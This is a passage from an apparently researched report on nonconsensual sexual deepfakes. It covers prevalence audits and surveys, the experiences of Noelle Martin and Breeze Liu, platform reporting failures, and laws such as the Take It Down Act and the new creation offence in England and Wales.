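"Associated with" covers more than having a deepfake online. Shultz sorted the results into six categories, only one of which was sites actively hosting a deepfake. Two others covered pages that placed a link to a generation tool beside a politician's biographical details, with or without photographs to use. He calls these pages "gateways" because a visitor can go from an ordinary portrait to a fabricated nude in a few clicks. He also counted search records left over from pages, some of them requests for someone to make an image, and results from sites that the authorities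 had removed. The figure of 138 women is therefore not a count of women with a deepfake in circulation. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search records.

Shultz also searched for 100 invented names as a check. Seven matched the names of real pornography performers, and the other 93 returned nothing. He takes this as confirmation that the sites target particular people, and the 93 empty results do support that. The seven matches raise a doubt about his count, though, because he also found 7% of women parliamentarians. If politicians share names with performers as often as invented people do, the count depends on how well he told them apart. That is easy when a gateway page includes the politician's biography, but harder when there is only a search record.

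Women who were ministers or party leaders had substantially higher exposure than other women in parliament. Countries with laws specifically against deepfakes did not have lower exposure, and Umbach and colleagues similarly found victims in countries that had such laws. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the laws work, because many of them are recent (Italy's dates only from October 2025) and a politician's image may be on a site hosted in another country.

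After the seizure of one prolific deepfake site, Shultz tested whether its pages still appeared in search results. More than a month later, he could still find 47 records from the site through Google. The pages were gone, but a listing can still connect a woman's name with deepfake pornography when an employer or a voter looks her up. Because the test covered only one site, it can't show how long such records usually last. Removing sites did help in other cases, as when the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight domains shortly before Shultz published, which ended the exposure of 19 members.

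### Why surveys find more men and audits find more women

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that nonconsensual intimate imagery overwhelmingly targets women and girls. The audit fits that conclusion, but men reported more abuse than women did in both the RMIT survey and the 2019 survey.

Surveys and audits differ partly because they measure different things. An audit of websites can't find images shared with friends in a group chat, or threats that were never carried out. Men may encounter more of the abuse that audits miss, as Idris's joke images of a male friend and the extortion of Lincoln suggest. In the perpetrator data that Hedrih describes, people who had shared images more often reported sharing ones of men (56%) than of women (41%), and the most common reason they gave was fun or a joke. This is the best evidence that many of the male victims are real, because it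 comes from perpetrators. But it rests on few respondents, because only 3.2% of the sample had created, shared or threatened to share such images.

Audits also search sites where women are more likely to appear. Shultz's list included sites for candid pictures of women, and pornography sites that serve mostly heterosexual men will naturally have few images of male politicians. This can explain some of the gap, but hardly a ratio of more than 30 to one. Shultz also cites research by AI Forensics, published in July, on the most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An estimated 95% of attempts to sexualise a picture with these tools targeted women. The resulting images may never have been published, so a tendency to publish images of women and keep images of men private cannot alone explain the gap.

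Women may be less likely than men to know that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them. A man whose friends make one as a joke will usually see it, and an extortionist has to tell his victim about the image. Someone who makes a fake nude from a colleague's photograph for his own use has good reason to keep it secret. If all respondents answered truthfully and every male victim knew, nearly two thirds of female victims would have to be unaware for men and women to have the same true rate of 10.2%. That is possible, but a survey cannot confirm it by asking women about images they do not know exist.

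Men may also be more likely to say they were victims when they were not. Clicking yes by mistake would not produce the gap if both sexes did it equally often, because both figures would rise. If the true rate were 3.8% for both sexes and women answered accurately, almost 7% of male non-victims would have to say they were victims. That seems high, but some men may count crude joke edits that women would not think to mention, and others may not take the survey seriously.

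In the RMIT data, men, younger adults, people with disabilities and people from ethnic minorities are overrepresented among both victims and perpetrators. Careless or joking respondents would produce this pattern because they tend to say yes to everything, and so would groups of friends who make fakes of one another. Powell and colleagues found that having committed image-based sexual abuse predicted having experienced it, which fits either explanation. They also found that gender did not predict the overall extent of victimisation across all kinds of image.

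It is well established that public sexual deepfakes depict women almost exclusively. It is much less certain that men are victims more often overall, because the surveys that found this share the weaknesses of self-reporting and online panels. The discrepancy is probably due more to the different measures used and to women not knowing about hidden images of themselves than to false answers, though the size of each effect is guesswork.

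### Estimates for teenagers

Figures for minors vary even more. Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, surveyed people aged 13 to 20 and found that 6% had been victims of deepfake nudes. Chad Steel of George Mason University, surveying American teenagers for a paper published in March 2026, found 36.3%. An Australian survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 implies about 1.7%.

The Australian survey used the narrowest question. For *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026), Cubitt, Logos and colleagues first asked respondents whether anyone had ever used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of them without consent, and 6.4% said yes. The researchers then asked this group whether any of the incidents involved AI, and 26.0% said yes. That is the 1.7% of all respondents, or about 32 people.

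Several features of this method lower the figure. It excludes images that someone made but did not share. Cubitt and colleagues counted respondents who didn't know whether AI was involved as having answered no. A teenager might also answer no to the first question because she doesn't consider a fabricated nude an image "of you". But the follow-up question's definition of AI use included generated voices and chatbots, so some of the 32 may not have had a deepfake made of them.

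Steel's 36.3% does not look like a safe estimate for teenagers in general. In his sample, 55.3% of the teenagers had themselves made at least one image with a nudification tool, while only 1.7% of the Australians had used AI to generate pornographic content before 18. The two questions differ, and a teenager who tried a tool on his own photograph might not call the result pornographic, but a gap that large suggests that the samples differ too, or that one group answered much more freely. If more than half of Steel's respondents use these tools, it is less surprising that over a third have been victims. Thorn's 6% is more plausible, although its sample includes young adults, who have had more years to become victims.

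The Australian data appear to repeat the gender puzzle, though the difference in image sharing is small. About 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls surveyed said someone had shared images of them and AI was involved. That is some 18 boys and 13 girls, too small a difference to conclude much from. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse "disproportionately targeted boys". Among teenagers whose images had been shared, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved, but more girls than boys had had images shared (7.5% against 5.0%). The gap is larger for adults asking minors for sexual talk or images, which involved AI for about 1.5% of all boys and 0.5% of all girls. Colm Gannon, who heads the child-protection organisation that funded the survey, told EducationHQ, in *AI has entered online child sexual victimisation space in range of insidious ways*, that young men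 are more vulnerable to sexual extortion, which could explain this gap.

The overall Australian rate has not visibly risen since nudify apps arrived. A 2021 national study found that someone had shared sexual images of 7.6% of young people before they turned 18, compared with 6.4% in 2026. Fabricated images may have partly replaced real ones, or the older survey question may not capture fabricated images.

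Police and school records would give a far lower count than any of these surveys. More than a third of the Australian teenagers who had experienced any kind of online sexual victimisation had told no other person. Of those who told someone or something, 13.2% told an authority such as a teacher, the police or a helpline, and 18.7% told an AI chatbot.

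## Noelle Martin and Breeze Liu: removing images and changing the law

Noelle Martin, an Australian lawyer and researcher, and Breeze Liu, an American technology founder, each found sexual images of themselves online and got little help from websites or the authorities. Martin set out to change the law, while Liu founded a company to find and remove such images and later campaigned for a US federal law.

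### Martin and the Australian laws

Martin was 18 when she discovered manipulated sexual images of herself, according to Joyful Heart Foundation's *Noelle and Adam* (2025). Strangers had taken ordinary photographs from her social media and posted them on pornography sites, The Next Web (2018) reported. This was around 2012, five years before the word "deepfake" was in use, and the early images were photoshopped. Perpetrators later made deepfakes of her too. They retaliated against her campaigning with a wave of fakes, Nicholas Kristof reported in *The Deepfake Porn of Kids and Celebrities That Gets Millions of Views* (2024).

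In Vice's *How It Feels to Find Your Face Photoshopped Onto Internet Porn*, Martin called her struggle with the images "a never-ending battle" that she would never control. Australia had no law against distributing intimate images at the time, according to Euronews (2023). Martin told Euronews that taking images down is only part of the problem, because a perpetrator who faces no consequences can carry on. She told Vice that she never wanted to become a campaigner and would probably have chosen another option if there had been one.

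New South Wales passed an intimate-images law in 2017. According to *Noelle Martin*, a speaker biography from Wonder Women Tech, Martin stood beside the attorneys general of New South Wales and Western Australia as they announced offences of recording or distributing intimate images without consent, or threatening to do so. It is hard to know how much she influenced the laws. The attorneys general evidently valued her support, since they choose who joins them at a press conference, but researchers were also pressing for reform. In a chapter about her campaign, Martin says only that she helped to bring about the reforms "in some small way".

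In 2024 the federal parliament made it a crime to transmit sexual material online without the depicted person's consent, whether or not it was created or altered with technology. The maximum sentence is six years, according to the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Will criminalising deepfake images and videos protect women and girls*. Martin welcomed the plan in The Canberra Times' *Government crackdown on non-consensual content*, but warned that police would struggle to identify perpetrators and enforce the law across borders.

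The federal offence applies only when someone uses the internet to transmit the material, so it does not cover making a deepfake and keeping it. Gotsis (2025) explains in *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW* that the federal offence therefore cannot fill the gaps in the state's own offences. When Monash Lens published *Legal loopholes don't help victims of sexualised deepfakes abuse*, Victoria was the only state that specifically prohibited making a sexual deepfake. In 2025 New South Wales announced plans to make producing one an offence with a maximum sentence of three years, and a South Australian bill proposed four years.

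Australian victims also have an option that does not depend on the police. The eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, can order individuals and websites to remove sexual deepfakes. In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo*, the Federal Court imposed a penalty of more than £220,000 on a man who had posted deepfakes and at first refused to take them down. Durham University's *Professor Clare McGlynn's research helps shape landmark deepfake abuse ruling in Australia* (2025) reports that McGlynn gave expert evidence in the case. The commissioner's powers come closest to what Martin lacked in 2012, although an order has little effect on an anonymous operator abroad.

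Martin qualified as a lawyer, which she told CBS News was the only thing she had ever wanted to do. She said the abuse "robs you of your career", particularly in a profession that depends so much on a person's name and image. By 2024 she was a researcher at the University of Western Australia's law school. Martin describes damage to her career that has already happened, while most victims in the Australian interviews feared future damage to their work. This is her own account, and nobody can know how her career would have gone without the abuse. Employers rarely tell applicants that a search result put them off, so a victim may never be able to prove this kind of loss.

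### Liu and the images on Microsoft's servers

In April 2020 a college friend told Liu that a video of her was on Pornhub. Liu has said publicly that she came close to suicide that day. Someone had recorded the nude video without her knowledge, according to Kristof, and it was soon on many other pornography sites. Someone then apparently used it to make deepfakes.

Reports disagree about whether the original video was real. South China Morning Post's *Chinese-American victim of deepfake porn attack by man she spurned*, which drew on an interview in *People*, described it as a fake that used Liu's face. Kristof is probably right that it was real, since he worked on his article with Liu, and a later podcast, Pioneers of AI's *How to use AI to fight online image abuse*, and a profile in TheStreet give the same account. The number of deepfakes is also unclear. The podcast introduces Liu as the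 subject of more than 800 synthetic videos, but Kristof's figure of 832 counts links, many of which presumably led to copies of the real recording. Her case is therefore evidence about removing sexual images in general more than about deepfakes in particular.

Liu reported the video to the police and said she had clear evidence of who was responsible. The police opened a case, but an officer asked whether she had ever engaged in prostitution, and the case made no progress. The FBI later told her it had no jurisdiction, while the local police told her that anything "cyber related" belonged to the FBI. One nonprofit dismissed the matter as a boy's "one tiny mistake", she told TheStreet in Bend Bulletin's *How one deepfake revenge porn victim is changing the system* (2024).

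For three years Liu avoided finding out how far the images had spread. Before she went public in Kristof's article, a British organisation searched for the images and sent her a spreadsheet of links, but it could not request removals because she was not a British citizen. She then found Point de Contact, a French hotline, which got many of the images taken down.

This left 142 items on servers belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. Point de Contact was one of Microsoft's "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a company agrees to treat as reliable. Liu also supplied her passport and a statement, but the items were still online in April 2024, when Microsoft told TheStreet that it was investigating. Liu said the company became interested only once she was an activist. She told Pioneers of AI that she and her supporters eventually had to "corner" Microsoft's head of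 trust and safety at a conference. Pornhub let viewers download the video, so she assumes that copies survive elsewhere.

Microsoft has not given a detailed account of its side. A cloud company rents servers to other businesses, so it may be slower to act against a customer's website than a social network is to delete a post. That could explain some delay, but it is unlikely to explain a delay of years after a trusted organisation had supplied the links.

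### Whether Alecto AI works

Liu registered her company, Alecto AI, in 2021 and paid for much of it herself. A user of its free app first passes a "liveness check", which confirms that a real person is in front of the camera. This is meant to stop a stalker from searching for someone else's face. The app then uses facial recognition to look for images of the user. If the user wants one removed, Alecto contacts the platform. Liu says platforms and governments will eventually pay for the service.

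Alecto AI's facial recognition can only find images in places it can search. According to the company's app-store listing in April 2024, the app was in a pilot phase, used a closed database and could not guarantee full coverage or accuracy. Liu told TheStreet that she had given up searching the wider web in favour of partnerships with platforms, and that one of the biggest, which she did not name, would soon join a pilot. By February 2026, the company was offering in its listing to search social and streaming platforms, flag images that appear manipulated, preserve evidence and help users submit removal requests.

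There is no good public evidence of how well the app works. In reviews from 2024, users mostly express gratitude that it exists and don't describe any image it found or removed. A useful test would report how many known images the app finds, how often it matches the wrong person and how many removals follow. Even an accurate version would miss images in private chats, and it wouldn't help a sex worker whose body appears in a deepfake with someone else's face. Users also have to give a company a scan of their face, and people whose images strangers have already misused may reasonably hesitate to do that.

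But the design addresses a real problem. Liu could not bear to read even the titles of the links in her spreadsheet, and a service that finds and reports images spares the victim from having to look at them.

### How platforms respond to victims' reports

Martin and Liu are unusual because they became public figures. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 13 victims in the United States who did not. The interviews took place between April and August 2025 and lasted 106 minutes on average. The researchers recruited participants through Instagram advertisements, university lists, social media accounts popular with victims and an advocacy organisation. They studied image-based sexual abuse broadly, and most of the cases they describe involve real images.

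Qiwei and colleagues interpret the interviews through "institutional betrayal", the theory that when someone turns to an institution after a trauma, the institution can add to the harm by ignoring, disbelieving or punishing her. Psychologists developed the theory to study institutions such as universities, churches and the military, and they measure institutional betrayal with a 12-item questionnaire about what the institution did. Qiwei and colleagues include platforms among these institutions because victims depend on them. Only the platform can delete the image, suspend the account and hand over evidence of who posted it.

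The researchers used the questionnaire to sort what participants said and did not ask them to fill it in. Under its usual scoring, a single item is enough to count as betrayal, so the researchers unsurprisingly found plenty of it in long interviews about bad experiences. Betrayal also usually presupposes trust, which fits a participant who expected Reddit to keep her safe but fits Martin less well, since she presumably never trusted the pornography sites that published her pictures.

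They found specific faults in the platforms' reporting systems. One participant wanted to report an account for impersonation, harassment and sexual content but had to choose one, and searched online for the option most likely to succeed. Another had deleted abusive messages on Discord, a chat service, because she could not stand to see them, and then could not report them. On Reddit, she could not report the man who threatened her because she had repeatedly blocked and unblocked him.

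Some victims had to handle the images again to get them removed. One study participant, called P8, had to take screenshots of stolen nude photographs and send them to Google, and worried that hackers might steal them from Google. The websites put the images back after each removal, and P8 filled in Google's form four to six times, sometimes every two or three days.

Participants objected most to silence and delay. Tumblr left one woman's picture up for two weeks, and by then other people had downloaded it and posted it elsewhere. Platforms commonly kept an image visible while they reviewed reports, which gave people more time to copy it. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Mapping the Burden* (2026) compared seven large platforms and found the same practice, so the problem extends beyond these 13 participants.

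Liu's experience looks fairly typical in these respects. A police officer pointed out to P8 that P8 had taken the photographs, which resembles the questions Liu faced. Platforms were more responsive to participants with lawyers, as they were to Liu once she had publicity. Even so, one lawyer needed almost seven weeks and several lawsuits to find out from Instagram who was sending abusive messages. Most victims have neither a lawyer nor a newspaper column about them, so Liu probably had more help than most.

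Three participants, all under 18 when the abuse happened, could stop dealing with reports within a day. Platforms may act faster on images of minors because they are illegal to possess. One participant said Tumblr had a system for recognising known images of child abuse but did not use it for images of adults. That explanation is only a guess, because there were so few cases and two other participants who were minors waited months. The study also included only people who had at least started a report, so it provides little evidence about victims who gave up before that.

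### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, was the first American federal law to make publishing sexual deepfakes of adults a crime. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, summarise the offence as "knowingly publishing" an intimate image, whether authentic or synthetic, without consent. The Act also covers some threats to publish, but not making an image and keeping it.

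Liu campaigned for the Act in meetings with members of Congress and at the White House. Many others also worked for it, so the word "spearheaded" in her biography on the Pioneers of AI page is too strong. One of the others was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had fabricated nude images of her. Her case showed lawmakers how easily a schoolchild could become a victim.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to provide a way to request removal. They must take down the image and any identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The duty applies to services that provide a forum for users' content, such as social media, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. It began by sending companies warning letters and opening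 a complaints website, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and send the victim updates. Participants in Qiwei and colleagues' study had asked for much the same thing.

A 48-hour limit could have greatly helped the woman whose picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks. It would have helped P8 less, who would still have had to find and report each new copy. An edited copy may not count as identical, and a request to one platform does not bind others. It is also doubtful that the Act would have helped Liu with Microsoft, because a company that rents out servers does not clearly provide a forum for users' content. The duty might have fallen only on the websites using Azure.

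Websites set up to share such images may ignore the law or move. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) cites earlier research in which online communities responded to restrictions by moving to platforms with weaker moderation. The 48-hour duty will probably work best on large companies that have something to lose by breaking the law. Their platforms are also where a victim's friends and colleagues are most likely to see an image.

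### Free speech and false reports

The main objection to the removal duty is that it could lead platforms to delete lawful material. A company risks a large penalty for leaving up a reported image but very little for wrongly removing one. With 48 hours to decide, many companies will find it safest to delete whatever anyone reports. People could then use false reports to take down consensual sexual images, journalism or political satire. A government could also enforce the law mainly against platforms it dislikes.

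Some of these critics work on behalf of victims. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American organisation that campaigns against image-based abuse, wanted a federal offence but warned that the removal duty could be misused and could harm victims. For example, false reports might take up the time of staff who should be handling real ones.

Tumblr offers a precedent for platforms overreacting to a new law. After Congress passed two laws in 2018 that made platforms liable for facilitating sex trafficking, Tumblr banned all nudity, including images that people had shared willingly. Qiwei and colleagues call this a collective punishment, and it harmed some victims, since several of their participants valued being able to share sexual images by choice. But the ban also finally removed the pictures of a woman who had spent years asking Tumblr to delete them and had prepared a lawsuit.

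When Pioneers of AI asked Liu about the criticism, she said that consent is a much clearer test than the ones platforms use for hate speech, and that Congress can amend the law if it works badly. The person in the picture knows whether she consented, but a moderator sees only an image and a claim about it, and someone filing a malicious report will make the same claim as a victim. One of Qiwei and colleagues' participants suggested a more practical process, in which the victim would sign a statement that she appears in the image and did not consent, and the poster would have a chance to reply. If the platform hid the image in the meantime, a mistake would take the post down for a few days rather than permanently. This seems better than leaving everything up or deleting it for good, although a few days can matter a lot to a news story.

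Danielle Citron's work partly supports both sides. The duties she proposed for companies that host intimate images support a removal law in principle. But in a 2007 article that Qiwei and colleagues quote, she warned that automated decisions can take away the procedural safeguards people need to challenge them. Large platforms will probably rely on automation to meet a 48-hour deadline. Together, her arguments support a duty to remove images, with a proper appeal.

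By contrast, Qiwei and colleagues think the Act leaves platforms too much freedom to decide what counts as a valid report. They want minimum standards for reporting systems and a central service that removes images on a victim's behalf. This service could also get better at recognising false reports, which might partly answer the free-speech objection.

### The creation offence in England and Wales

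England and Wales have gone further than the United States in one respect. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it, or to ask someone else to create one. Requesting an image is an offence even if nobody produces it, according to DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026).

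McGlynn, who had argued that making a sexual deepfake is wrong even if nobody else sees it, helped draft changes to the government's proposals. Durham University's *Reforming Criminal Laws on Deepfakes and Image-based Sexual Abuse* credits her with helping base the offence on consent and extend it to cover requests for deepfakes. Because the offence is based on consent, prosecutors need not prove that the maker sought to humiliate the victim or obtain sexual gratification. An offence that depended on motive might have protected perpetrators who said the image was a joke, which was the most common excuse among the Australian perpetrators.

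The Act became law in the summer of 2025, but the offence did not take effect until 6 February 2026. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), critics accused the government of stalling, and ministers acted after a scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to sexualise photographs.

The English law helps victims most when their images have not spread. A woman who finds deepfakes of herself on her partner's computer can report a crime in England, while the Take It Down Act does not help her unless he publishes them or makes a threat. But the offence does not itself get images removed. In April 2026 DLA Piper described a proposed amendment to another bill that would require platforms to remove images within 48 hours and use digital fingerprints to stop people from uploading them again. Fingerprinting would have spared P8 much of the repeated reporting.

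Police will rarely learn about an image that its maker keeps to himself, so prosecutions will probably depend on victims finding files by accident or officers searching a device for another reason. Some victims may not want a prosecution at all. RMIT University's *Without centring victim-survivors, image-based abuse laws fall short* (2026) lists fast removal, a sincere apology and meaningful consequences for the perpetrator among the things victims ask for.
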